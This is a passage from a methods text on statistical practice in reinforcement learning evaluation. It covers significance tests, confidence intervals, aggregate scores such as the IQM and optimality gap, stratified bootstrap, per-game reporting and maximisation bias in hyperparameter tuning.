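Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, give an extreme case of test games that are not independent. They trained a language model to play Connect Four with and without an extra reward for good moves, three times each, and played 180 test games with each version. The version without the extra reward won 75 games and the other won 65. The result differed in ten matched games, all in favour of the version without the extra reward. McNemar's test uses only those ten games and, like the sign test, compares them with coin tosses, which gives p = 0.002. The test assumes that the ten games are independent, but all ten were the same game, repeated move for move,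 from a single pair of training runs.

Luan and colleagues count training runs as the replicates and treat the games as measurements within each run. They trained seven more pairs of runs, with and without the extra reward. The reward helped in two pairs, hurt in two and made no difference in three, with effects ranging from −17 to +17 percentage points. A sign test on those seven pairs gives p = 1.

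*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (Jerge, Pelczar and Downes, 2026) has a subtler version of the problem. The paper uses reinforcement learning to improve a model that answers questions about images, and adds random noise inside the network to vary the model's attempts during training. The main comparison used two models trained with the noise and two trained without it. Average accuracy on five sets of questions unlike the training data was 52.8% with the noise and 51.9% without it. Pooling both training runs gave 21,342 pairs of answers, on which McNemar's test gave p = 0.00027.

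That p-value is strong evidence that these particular trained models differ on questions of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about the training method, because each version was trained only twice. The gains in the two pairs of runs were 1.0 and 0.7 points. A paired t-test on those two numbers gives p ≈ 0.11, and a sign test on two pairs can't give a p-value below 0.5. Both gains were positive, so the method may well help, but two pairs are too few to tell. Jerge and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure differences between models, not variation between training runs, and that they left about 15 tests uncorrected for multiple comparisons.

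A study can also pool complete training runs over several games. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) compressed the store of past experience that agents such as DQN learn from. The study trained agents ten times on each of 12 Atari games and compared its method with an ordinary store of the same reduced size. The method won 82 of the 120 paired runs with a store of 100,000 steps and 80 of 120 with 20,000. A sign test gives p < 0.001 in both cases.

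The runs here are separate trainings, so the test is valid for the null hypothesis that neither algorithm has an advantage on any game. Under that hypothesis, the 120 results are like fair coin tosses. But rejecting it shows only that the algorithms differ on at least one game. The new method could win 80 of the 120 pairs by winning about two-thirds of the pairs on every game, or by winning all 40 pairs on four games and splitting the other 80 evenly.

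The test also can't show whether the advantage would carry over to new games. For that question the sample size is the number of games, 12, however many runs each one has. A sign test over the games would need one algorithm to be ahead on at least 10 of 12 to reach p < 0.05. Compared with a store of a million steps, the method with a store of 100,000 was ahead on six games, tied on one and slightly behind on five, which gives p = 1. Applying even a significant result to new games would assume that the 12 games are like a random sample, but Panahi and colleagues chose them deliberately, including seven for variety.

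### The dispute over using tests at all

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests. They argue that tests sort results into "significant" and "not significant", and that readers then wrongly take a non-significant result as evidence of no difference and a significant one as evidence that the difference matters.

Their data illustrate the first mistake. On Atari 100k, the improvement of an algorithm called SPR over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game but became significant with more, so a paper that reported "no improvement" after ten runs would have been wrong. This mistake is more likely than the second when there are few runs per game. The second is a risk with very large samples, such as 21,342 pooled answers, where a gain of less than one percentage point can look overwhelming.

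Colas and colleagues take the opposite view, that a claim that one algorithm beats another needs a statistical test. With only a few runs, the worse algorithm can easily have the higher average, and a test with a threshold fixed in advance limits how often researchers report differences that don't exist. They also warn that a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few runs. Both sides therefore agree on how to interpret such a result, but disagree about whether authors and readers will interpret it that way in practice.

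Patterson and colleagues take a position between these two. They prefer the paired t-test to checking whether two separate intervals overlap, but they would rather see an interval for the difference than either. With enough runs, a test will find any difference between two algorithms, however small, while an interval shows how large it is. Researchers can report an effect size alongside a p-value, such as Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation, but Patterson and colleagues find these measures often hard to interpret. For A and B, *d* is 0.36, based on a pooled standard deviation of 19.5 that describes neither algorithm. A difference of seven points, with an interval from −13 to 27, is much clearer. Three of the four researchers also co-wrote *Endpoint Replay*, which uses sign tests, so their preference for intervals isn't absolute.

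For a single game, the choice between Welch's test and Welch's interval is only about presentation. The 95% interval shows whether the difference is significant at 0.05 and also gives the range of plausible differences, so it is the better one to print if there is room for only one. Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals for scores pooled over many games, but report that the same method needs at least 20 to 30 runs on a single game. With five runs, a Welch interval is safer, and it uses the calculation that Colas and colleagues recommend.

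Tests have an advantage over intervals when there is no obvious quantity to put an interval around, as with the hypothesis that the algorithms perform equally on every game. An exact permutation test also needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Intervals don't remove the problem of testing many games. A reader who checks which of 57 games have a 95% interval that excludes zero is running 57 tests, and can expect about three false positives if the algorithms are equal. The Bonferroni correction raises the confidence level for each game from 95% to 99.91%, which makes every interval a little more than twice as wide when there are five runs per algorithm and the spreads are equal.

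## Per-game results and aggregate scores

A paper that compares two algorithms on 57 games has 57 differences to report, and few readers will work through them all. Most papers therefore add an aggregate score, one number that summarises an algorithm's performance across all the games, and usually base the abstract's claim about which algorithm is better on it. There are several ways to compute this score, and they can rank the algorithms differently.

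### Five ways to combine games

Suppose two algorithms, X and Y, are run once on each of four games. The scores are human-normalised, so 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference.

| Game | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Y |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Y |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Y |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.0 | X |

In general, an algorithm has *N* runs on each of *M* games, and *x*ₘₙ is the score of run *n* on game *m*. The mean averages the runs on each game and then averages the games:

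x̄ₘ = (1/*N*) Σₙ *x*ₘₙ

mean = (1/*M*) Σₘ x̄ₘ

X has a mean of 2.5 and Y a mean of 1.15. Game 4 supplies 80% of X's total.

The median is the middle one of the *M* game averages, or the midpoint of the middle two when *M* is even. It is 0.95 for X and 1.05 for Y. The other averages affect the median only by being above or below the middle, so an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing its median.

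The interquartile mean (IQM) pools all *M* × *N* scores across games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With four scores, that leaves the middle two, so the IQM equals the median. On 26 games with five runs each, the median is the mean of only the two middle game averages, while the IQM averages about 65 runs.

The optimality gap measures how far the runs fall short of a target γ, usually 1, and gives no credit for exceeding it:

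optimality gap = (1/*MN*) Σₘ Σₙ max(0, γ − *x*ₘₙ)

X falls short by 0.9 on game 1 and by 0.1 on game 2, so its gap is 1.0/4 = 0.25. Y's gap is 0.125, and a lower gap is better.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other on the same game, averaged over the games. If Y has *K* runs with scores *y*ₘⱼ, then

P(X > Y) = (1/*M*) Σₘ [ (1/*NK*) Σᵢ Σⱼ S(*x*ₘᵢ, *y*ₘⱼ) ]

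where S is 1 if X's run scored higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The part in square brackets is the rank test's count of won pairings, turned into a share. In the earlier ten-run example, algorithm B won 80 of its 100 pairings with algorithm A, which makes 0.8 for that game. Here Y wins three games out of four, so P(Y > X) is 0.75.

| Aggregate | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 1.15 | X |
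| Median | 0.95 | 1.05 | Y |
| IQM | 0.95 | 1.05 | Y |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.125 | Y |
| Probability of beating the other | 0.25 | 0.75 | Y |

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM in place of the median and the optimality gap in place of the mean, with the probability of improvement as a supplement. They object to the mean because a single game can dominate it, as game 4 does for X, and to the median because it needs many runs. The IQM is a compromise between the two. Statisticians have known since John Tukey's work in 1960 that trimming the extremes gives a more precise average when the data have heavy tails and a slightly less precise one when they are normally distributed.

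Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that no single aggregate is enough. They suggest others for particular questions, such as the mean of the lowest quarter of runs for progress on the hardest games. This mean, which includes the low scores that the IQM drops, is 0.1 for X and 0.5 for Y.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile is the cumulative curve described earlier, drawn over all the games at once. It gives the share of runs that score above each level τ:

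F(τ) = (1/*M*) Σₘ (1/*N*) Σₙ 1[*x*ₘₙ > τ]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

| Score level τ | Runs of X above it | Runs of Y above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% |

Y's curve is at or above X's up to a score of 2, and X's is higher from 2 to 8. A reader can find most of the aggregates on the plot. If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve. For X that area is 2.5, of which 1.5 lies between the scores 2 and 8, where only game 4 contributes. The optimality gap is the area above the curve to the left of a score of 1. The IQM is twice the area under the curve between the heights of 25% and 75%.

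If one algorithm's curve is never below the other's and is higher somewhere, that algorithm is ahead on every aggregate that can be read off the plot. This rarely happens on a large suite. On the full Atari benchmark, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score, but fewer above lower thresholds. Authors sometimes stretch the horizontal axis to give the crowded part of the plot more room, but areas on the plot then no longer match the mean or the IQM.

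An older kind of profile counts games instead of runs, using each game's average score. Agarwal and colleagues advise against it because it gives a biased estimate and because one extreme run can change whether a game's average is above a given score. When the profile counts runs, one run can change the height of the curve by at most 1/*MN*, where *M* is the number of games and *N* is the number of runs per game.

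A profile doesn't show which games the scores came from. Shuffling Y's four scores among the games would leave its profile, mean, median, IQM and optimality gap unchanged. Only the probability of improvement could change, since it compares the algorithms game by game.

### The stratified bootstrap

Every aggregate comes from a limited number of runs, so it needs an interval. The stratified bootstrap adapts the ordinary bootstrap to several games:

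1. Resample the *N* runs of each game separately, with replacement.
2. Put the resampled scores of all *M* games together and compute the aggregate.
3. Repeat both steps many times and read the interval off the sorted results, as on a single game. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 resamples for an aggregate and 2,000 for the band around a profile.

Each game is a stratum, and every resample contains the same games with the same number of runs. The interval therefore shows how much the aggregate would change if someone repeated the training on these games, but not how much it would change on other games. It also requires more than one run per game. X and Y have one run each on four games, so every resample would be identical and the interval would have zero width.

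With so few runs, only the list of games can be resampled. About 32% of such resamples (0.75⁴) would leave out game 4, which would lower X's mean from 2.5 to 1.0 or less. Agarwal and colleagues resampled both games and runs for 55 Atari games and got much wider intervals than from resampling runs alone. These wider intervals are meant for claims about a larger population of games, but the Atari suite is not a random sample from such a population.

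### The Atari 100k re-analysis

In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues tested how much the aggregate scores in published papers depended on chance. They took five algorithms from the Atari 100k benchmark (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR), all descended from Rainbow, and trained each one 100 times on all 26 games. With a second version of DrQ and another 100 runs per game of DER, they had 18,200 runs, which took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. They then drew small sets of runs at random 100,000 times and computed the median score that a paper with that many runs would have reported.

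The medians varied widely. Some published medians were far from the expected value estimated from the 100 runs, and DER may have been better than OTR, although the papers ranked OTR higher.

The median was also biased, meaning that it was wrong on average and not only in individual experiments. Suppose an algorithm's true averages on three games are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and that with few runs, each of the two higher averages is independently measured as 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The first game is always the lowest, so the median is the smaller of the other two. It is 0.6 only if both are measured as 0.6, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.4 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.45 rather than the true 0.5. If the first game's true average were 0.9 instead, the median would be the larger of the other two, with an expected value of 0.55. The direction of the bias therefore depends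 on the algorithm, and the bias can make two algorithms with the same true median appear different.

For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over DrQ. The IQM had much less bias. Its expected value for SPR changed by 0.006 between three runs and 100, compared with 0.05 for the median.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the median on this benchmark needed closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. They compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement with the median took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When the copy had no improvement, the two medians could still differ by 20% with 100 runs. The IQM detected the same improvements with far fewer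 runs.

To check the stratified bootstrap, they treated the aggregate over 200 runs of DER as the true value, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, and counted how many of the resulting 95% intervals contained it. With three runs per game the intervals were too narrow. Coverage was adequate from about ten runs per game for both the median and the IQM, although a simulation discussed in the section on how many runs are enough suggests otherwise. The ranking of these five algorithms is now only of historical interest, but many papers still report an aggregate over 26 games from a few runs.

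### Overlapping results on other suites

Agarwal and colleagues applied the same tools to scores that other researchers had published or sent them. On the full Atari benchmark, the paper that introduced M-IQN had claimed a better median than Rainbow, but the two algorithms' intervals overlapped heavily. The intervals for C51 and a version of DQN with a newer training procedure also overlapped heavily, although researchers generally considered C51 much better than DQN.

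Agarwal and colleagues compared nine algorithms on six simulated-robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. All but one of the papers introducing these algorithms had claimed to beat at least one of the others, but most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above those they claimed to improve on. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many of the reported improvements were due to chance. The overlapping intervals show that the published runs were too few to establish the claimed order, but they don't alone prove that the improvements were due to chance, because two intervals can overlap even when the algorithms differ.

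Procgen is a suite of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" computes the probability of improvement, from ten runs per game, for each pair of algorithms where a paper had claimed that one beat the other. Several of these probabilities were between 50% and 70%, and the one for UCB-DrAC against PLR was between 40% and 50%.

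A probability of improvement of 60% means that a random run of one algorithm has a 60% chance of outscoring a random run of the other, not that the claim of improvement has a 40% chance of being false. If both algorithms have normally distributed scores with the same spread, 60% corresponds to a difference of 0.36 standard deviations between their means, and 70% to 0.74. With enough runs, a researcher could be practically certain of a difference that small. Most of the Procgen improvements were therefore modest compared with the variation between runs, whether or not they were real.

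### The choice of aggregate can reverse a ranking

X and Y are invented, but the same thing happens in real results. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) compared seven algorithms on 56 Atari games with three runs per game. They included IMPALA, which trains on experience from many copies of a game at once, and IMPALA-Macro, a variant that chooses a sequence of actions at a time instead of a single action. The brackets show 95% stratified bootstrap intervals.

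| Algorithm | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 16.55 (16.07 to 17.07) | 2.33 (2.30 to 2.37) | 3.17 (3.08 to 3.23) |
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 (17.88 to 18.15) | 2.36 (2.22 to 2.45) | 2.69 (2.66 to 2.71) |

IMPALA-Macro has the higher mean, IMPALA has the higher IQM, and their medians don't clearly differ. The two algorithms' intervals don't overlap for either the mean or the IQM, so more runs would probably not resolve the disagreement. With three runs per game the intervals are likely to be too narrow, but they would have to be several times wider to close the gap in the IQM. A mean of 18 with an IQM of 2.7 implies that a few games with enormous scores account for most of the mean. IMPALA-Macro apparently does better on those games and worse on more ordinary ones. The paper's new algorithm, RL-D², has the highest score on all three aggregates, so its lead doesn't depend on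 which one is used.

The optimality gap can also conflict with the other aggregates. *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, which adds a reward to PPO for actions that were common in the agent's best episodes, lists published results for older algorithms on 49 games.

| Algorithm | Median | IQM | Optimality gap | Games above the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 46.5% | 52.1% | 0.484 | 13 |
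| PPO | 82.0% | 91.8% | 0.511 | 22 |

PPO is far ahead of DQN on the median and the IQM, but its optimality gap is slightly worse because it fell much further short of the human reference on the games where it didn't beat it. PPO would be the better choice for easy games, though DQN might be preferable if the main concern is total failure. Agarwal and colleagues saw a similar pattern among newer algorithms, which tended to improve on average but do worse on games where they were still below the human score.

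At least one of several aggregate scores will often favour a new method, so authors should choose their main aggregate before seeing the results and report the others beside it. If the aggregates disagree, it is most useful to show which games cause the disagreement.

### So can the choice of games

Without game 4, Y would beat X on every aggregate. Castro shows the same effect with DQN and Rainbow. He computed the IQM of both over several subsets of the Atari games, with five runs per game and stratified bootstrap intervals, and found that the ranking depended heavily on the subset. Most researchers regard Rainbow as clearly better than DQN, so if the choice of games can reverse their ranking, it can also reverse closer comparisons.

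*Optimistic Policy Regularization* shows how much the choice of games can shift an aggregate score. Its median score was 148.4% of the human reference on 49 games and 127.5% on all 56 that it tried. That 21-point drop is larger than its 8.4-point lead over the strongest older method, self-imitation learning. The paper has a fair reason for using the 49 games, since all the older methods have published scores for them. It also reports the lower figure and warns that the shift calls for caution about such comparisons.

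Testing on a subset of games can mislead a whole line of research. Patterson and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Taïga and colleagues of methods that reward an agent for visiting rarely seen situations. Researchers had tested these methods mainly on a few Atari games where rewards are hard to find. Over the whole suite, agents that occasionally acted at random did better than these methods.

Running every game takes a lot of compute, so researchers will keep using subsets. In 2023, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter proposed Atari-5 and a ten-game version. According to Castro, they used a statistical procedure to look for small sets of games on which algorithms rank in the same order as on the full suite. This is better than an arbitrary choice, and it prevents authors from picking the games that suit them. But a subset that predicts an overall ranking doesn't show where an algorithm works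 or why, and Castro notes that these subsets still serve to compare aggregate performance. He also asks authors to state which games they used to develop an algorithm and which they used to evaluate it, ideally with no overlap.

### Why pool games at all

Pooling helps because it makes a small number of runs informative. If the scores on every game have a standard deviation of σ between runs, then

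standard error of one game's average = σ/√*N*

standard error of the mean over all games = σ/√(*MN*)

With five runs on each of 26 games, an algorithm's mean score has a standard error of 0.45σ on one game and 0.09σ averaged over all the games, where σ is the standard deviation between runs, assumed equal across games. If a new algorithm improves every game by 0.25σ, the improvement on one game is 0.4 times the standard error of the difference between the two algorithms, so it would be very hard to detect. Over all 26 games it is twice the standard error, which is enough to notice.

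Patterson and colleagues demonstrate this with five algorithms, each run ten times on each of six small environments. In each environment, the confidence intervals overlap too much to show an order. Pooling each algorithm's 60 runs gives narrow intervals and a fairly clear order. They call such a group of environments a macro-environment. They suggest plotting only the pooled performance when there are too few runs for separate claims about each environment, although individual runs are still worth checking for signs of instability.

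Per-game tables are also hard to read. Ma and colleagues tested seven algorithms on 56 games, which makes 392 average scores before adding intervals. Agarwal and colleagues find such tables overwhelming beyond a few games, and note that authors often omit standard deviations to save space. The averages can also mislead. When Agarwal and colleagues plotted DER's 100 runs on each of the 26 games, most of the distributions were skewed, had long tails or had several peaks.

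Castro instead recommends less attention to aggregate performance and more analysis of individual games, because an algorithm's sensitivity to its hyperparameters and the training length it needs vary from game to game. He wants authors to ask which games improved, whether those games have something in common, whether earlier papers found the same pattern, and whether it holds when the hyperparameters change.

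The two recommendations differ because they assume different budgets and address different questions. With ten runs per game, the data may support a claim about the suite average but not one about Pong. A researcher who wants to explain why an algorithm does well on Pong needs more runs of Pong, and an aggregate won't help. Per-game results are still worth reporting, because readers can use them to find games to investigate even if the intervals are too wide to settle anything, but the paper has to avoid presenting them as findings.

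Grouping games by a shared property is a useful compromise between per-game results and a single aggregate score. Patterson and colleagues suggest, for example, pooling environments with image inputs separately from those that supply a few numbers. Each group's average then shows how methods perform on games with that property. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* does something similar after the fact. The new method was expected to do best on games where rewards are rare, so the paper divides the 49 games by a standard classification of how hard they are to explore. Compared with self-imitation learning, the median difference was 2.5 points in favour of the new method on the 14 hard games and 13.2 points against it on the 35 easy ones. This pattern fits the expectation, but the new method won only 9 of the 14 hard games (p = 0.42 in a sign test), and the paper presents the split only as description.

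### The case against declaring a winner

Under the heading "Ranking algorithms (maybe don't)", Patterson and colleagues doubt that a lead on a benchmark carries over to other problems. Their example of an explanation that does carry over is the "deadly triad", the insight that an algorithm can become unstable if it updates its estimates from other estimates, learns from actions taken under a different strategy, and stores what it learns in an approximation such as a neural network. It has lasted for decades because practitioners can use it to recognise the danger on a new problem, which they could not do from a table of scores. Patterson and colleagues also quote the operations researcher John Hooker, who wrote in 1995 that it would be absurd to base structural engineering on competitions to build whole bridges. Engineers learn more from controlled tests of their materials.

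They still consider benchmarks useful for checking that a new algorithm has no obvious fault. They would report large, clear differences, preferably with experiments that explain them, but they object to reviewers who demand a win on every benchmark before accepting a new idea.

Aggregates can also make a narrow result look broad. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* beats self-imitation learning on the median (148.4% against 140.0%), the IQM (196.9% against 160.9%) and the optimality gap (0.171 against 0.213), but it scores higher on only 26 of 49 games, about what chance would give. The median of the per-game differences is 1 point, with an interval from −57 to 25. The new algorithm was also run only once per game. In a separate experiment on ten games, its median was 4 points above plain PPO's with one set of seeds, 43 below with another and 51 above with a third.

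An aggregate can also miss an advantage. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that explore by choosing goals that are both new to them and within reach. Its method multiplies a novelty score by a reachability score. A more common approach adds the two, which requires a setting to balance them, and the right value depends on the scale of each score. Multiplying did at least as well as an additive variant in aggregate, but the clearer benefit was that it worked more reliably across environments, which an overall average alone would have understated.

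### The IQM on a single game

Papers sometimes use the IQM for individual games, which is a mistake. Trimming is meant to stop a few games with very high scores from dominating an average over a suite. When there is only one game, trimming just discards some of the algorithm's runs.

In the ten-run example, the IQM drops algorithm B's two failed runs and its two best, so B's score rises from a mean of 57 to an IQM of 69.2. A's IQM is 49.8, almost the same as its mean of 50, so B's lead grows from 7 points to 19.4.

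The IQM of 69.2 alone doesn't show B's failures, but an interval partly does. The percentile bootstrap interval for B's IQM runs from about 37 to 71, because nearly a third of the resamples contain three or more failures, more than the IQM fully trims.

Pooling runs across games can hide failures. If an algorithm fails in a fifth of its runs on every game, and the failed runs score lower than all the others, they are all in the lowest quarter of the pooled scores, which the IQM excludes. A paper that uses the IQM over many games should therefore also report the average of the lowest quarter or the number of failed runs.

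### Laying out results game by game

A good per-game table has a row for each game, with each algorithm's average score, the difference between the averages, an interval for that difference, and the number of runs. Besides the 56 Atari games, Ma and colleagues tested RL-D² on MinAtar, a set of five simplified versions of Atari games, with 20 runs per algorithm, and published averages with 95% intervals. The differences below are RL-D² minus DQN. The intervals for these differences are approximate, calculated from the half-widths *h*₁ and *h*₂ of the two published intervals as √(*h*₁² + *h*₂²).

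| Game (20 runs each) | DQN | RL-D² | Difference (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 1,160 | 184,300 | 183,100 (61,400 to 304,700) | Win |
| Breakout | 180 | 20,580 | 20,400 (13,300 to 27,300) | Win |
| Seaquest | 109 | 164 | 55 (−7 to 117) | Unclear |
| Freeway | 60.4 | 60.0 | −0.5 (−3.5 to 2.6) | About equal |
| Asterix | 284 | 52 | −232 (−404 to −60) | Loss |

RL-D² won two games by factors of more than 100 and lost one by a factor of five. The interval on Freeway is narrow enough to show that the two algorithms perform about equally there, while the interval on Seaquest is consistent with anything from no gain to a doubled score. Labeling both results "not significant" would hide this difference. The text beside the published table discusses the wins on Breakout and Space Invaders but doesn't mention Asterix.

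A per-game table is easy to read when it compares a new algorithm with the same older algorithm on every game. Authors often compare it instead with whichever older algorithm did best on each game. This comparison is harder to win, because the best of six noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. RL-D² beat the best older algorithm on 36 of the 56 full Atari games.

For a full suite, a plot of the differences is easier to read than a table. Each game has one row, with a dot for the difference in normalised score and a bar for its interval, and a vertical line marks zero. Because normalised differences can range from hundredths to dozens, the axis may need to be linear near zero and logarithmic further out, as in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*'s plot of its per-game effects. Plots that omit the intervals are common but much less useful.

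Sorting the games by the size of the difference makes patterns visible, but it also puts the luckiest results at the top. If two algorithms were equally good on all 57 games, the largest apparent win would still average about 2.3 standard errors, and so would the largest loss. The result at the top of the plot should therefore be repeated with new runs before an author tries to explain it. If the paper makes claims about particular games, the intervals also need a correction for multiple comparisons.

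Losses belong in the same plot as wins, drawn the same way. Patterson and colleagues think it unlikely that any algorithm will be best everywhere. They ask authors to check that their algorithm has the advantage they claim, then report both good and bad performance. A sentence in the main text can give the counts, such as "better on 2 games, worse on 1, about equal on 1 and unclear on 1". An abstract that gives an aggregate can include these counts too.

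Authors should also publish the score of every run. One row per run is enough, listing the algorithm, game, random seed, raw score, training length and whether the run failed. Six algorithms with five runs on each of 57 games make 1,710 rows, which is a small file. Agarwal and colleagues could re-analyse the Atari, Procgen and robot results because other researchers sent them individual runs. For three of the nine robot-control algorithms they had no individual runs and had to use a different kind of interval. They released all the runs they had, along with a software library, *rliable*, that computes the aggregates, profiles and intervals. With the individual runs, a reader who prefers another aggregate or doubts the choice of games can redo the comparison without training anything.

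## Sensitivity to hyperparameters

The intervals, tests and aggregate scores described so far apply to algorithms whose hyperparameters have all been chosen already. That choice can change a score as much as the choice of algorithm, and newer algorithms have more hyperparameters. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, excluding those that describe the network.

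A setting is one complete combination of hyperparameter values. Patterson and colleagues give three reasons for training an algorithm with several settings, and each calls for a different report.

| Purpose | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how the algorithm behaves | Many values, with enough runs of each to estimate its average | The scores at every value, with intervals |
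| Estimate its best-case performance | A search over settings, then new runs of the winner | The score from the new runs, the values searched and the rule for choosing |
| Predict how it will do in use | A setting, or a rule for finding one, fixed before any training on the target game | The score on the target game and where the setting came from |

### Sensitivity curves

A sensitivity curve plots an algorithm's average score against the value of one hyperparameter while the others stay fixed. Testing *H* values with *N* runs each takes *H* × *N* runs. Researchers commonly space learning rates by factors of two.

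If the curve of performance against a hyperparameter is nearly flat over a wide range, almost any value in that range will do, and the algorithm should be easy to set up on a new game. A narrow peak suggests that it will be harder to set up, but can also result from testing too few values, so Patterson and colleagues recommend testing more values around the peak before calling the algorithm sensitive.

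Suppose an author tries learning rates of 1/4096, 1/2048, 1/1024 and 1/512 and gets average scores of 20, 31, 44 and 58. The score is still rising at the largest learning rate, so the algorithm's best score might be close to 58 or far above it. The author has to try larger values to find out. If this algorithm is the baseline in a comparison, stopping at 1/512 probably overstates the new method's advantage.

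With many hyperparameters, at least one value will usually be near the edge of its search range by chance. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found that 85% of all settings they tried for one algorithm had at least one value within 5% of an edge. They therefore compared the best tenth of settings with all settings. For the typical algorithm, the best tenth were only 0.1 percentage points more likely to have a value near an edge, so the search ranges were probably wide enough.

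The best value also depends on what the author wants from the runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. A learning rate of 2⁻⁹ gave the highest average, 2⁻¹⁰ gave the best top runs, and 2⁻⁷ was best for avoiding very bad runs. A plot of averages alone would not show the last two results, so it helps to draw the individual runs on the curve as well.

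Showing that an algorithm fails takes a much wider hyperparameter search than showing that it succeeds. One working setting is enough to show that an algorithm can learn a game, but showing that it can't requires testing many closely spaced values. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that diverges in every run when its momentum (how much of the previous update carries over to the next) is 0.9. More runs at 0.9 would not show whether it also diverges at 0.1 or 0.99. This matters for the many papers that claim to fix a failure of an older algorithm, because the older algorithm might only have needed a different setting.

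### Maximisation bias

Researchers who want an algorithm's best-case performance usually try several settings and report the highest average. This overstates the algorithm's performance, even if every run is done properly.

Let μₕ be the true mean score with setting *h*, and Ḡₕ the average over the runs of that setting. Each Ḡₕ is correct on average. Call the truly best setting *h*\*. The highest observed average can't be lower than the observed average of *h*\*, so

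E[maxₕ Ḡₕ] ≥ E[Ḡ of *h*\*] = maxₕ μₕ

The left side is larger whenever another setting can score higher than *h*\* by chance, and otherwise the two sides are equal. The difference is called maximisation bias.

Suppose an author runs ten equally good settings five times each, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 between runs. Each setting's average score has a standard error of 10/√5 = 4.47. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the setting that scores highest looks on average 1.54 × 4.47 = 6.9 points better than it is.

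| Identical settings tried | Overestimate with 5 runs each | Overestimate with 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 5.9 |

An author who tries 100 settings of a new algorithm and ten of the baseline, with five runs per setting, would expect the new algorithm to lead by 4.3 points even if neither the algorithm nor the setting made any difference.

### Two-stage tuning

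The usual remedy is to separate choosing a setting from measuring it:

1. **Search.** Train every setting a few times and pick the one with the highest average.
2. **Final test.** Train the chosen setting again with new random seeds, usually many more of them, and report only these runs.

The final runs were not used to choose the setting, so their average is an unbiased estimate of its true mean. But the chosen setting may not be the best one. Suppose one of ten settings has a true mean of 55 and the other nine have a mean of 50, with the same scatter as before. A search with five runs per setting picks the better one only about 38% of the time. When it picks one of the others, a final test with 100 runs will give an interval of about 48 to 52, which is correct for that setting but excludes the 55 that the algorithm can reach.

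Patterson and colleagues call this overconfidence, because the interval reflects random variation in the final runs but not in the hyperparameter search. They still consider two-stage tuning a reasonable starting point, and much better than tuning by hand or reporting the scores from the search.

An author could measure the luck of the search by repeating the whole experiment, say 100 times, but few could afford it. Patterson and colleagues propose a bootstrap instead:

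1. Train each of the *H* settings *N* times. They suggest that *N* can be 10 instead of 30.
2. For each setting, draw one bootstrap resample of its scores and average it.
3. Record the highest of these *H* averages as one estimate of the tuned score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, using the same *H* × *N* runs, and report the mean and spread of the estimates.

The spread shows how much the tuned score depends on which runs happened to go well. But the mean is still too high, because the same resampled scores are used both to choose the setting and to measure it. In the example of ten identical settings, the mean would be about 9 points too high, compared with 7 for the simple maximum, because resampling adds noise to averages that were already noisy. To fix this, the author can change step 3 to score the winning setting on the runs that its resample left out. With ten runs, that is three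 or four on average.

### Equal tuning budgets

A fair comparison puts the same effort into tuning every algorithm. Patterson and colleagues ask authors to test at least the same number of settings for each. If authors test six values of a baseline's only hyperparameter, they should test six combinations for a new method with two hyperparameters, for example three values of one and two of the other. Authors who use an automatic search tool should give each algorithm the same number of trials, with the same number of runs and training steps per trial.

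*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), which studies agents that can ask an expert for advice during training, tuned each method with 30 trials of 20 runs. The new method, EDGE, had two hyperparameters that the others lacked, so its 30 trials had to cover a larger space. The paper then evaluated the best setting of each method with 100 new runs on three control tasks, and with 50 on a fourth because GPU memory was limited.

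New methods often add a hyperparameter to an old one, and setting it to zero often recovers the old algorithm. The new method's best setting then can't be worse than the old one's, because the new method can use every setting the old one can. With unlimited tuning, the new method is therefore almost guaranteed a small win, which is only meaningful if both methods had equally large hyperparameter searches.

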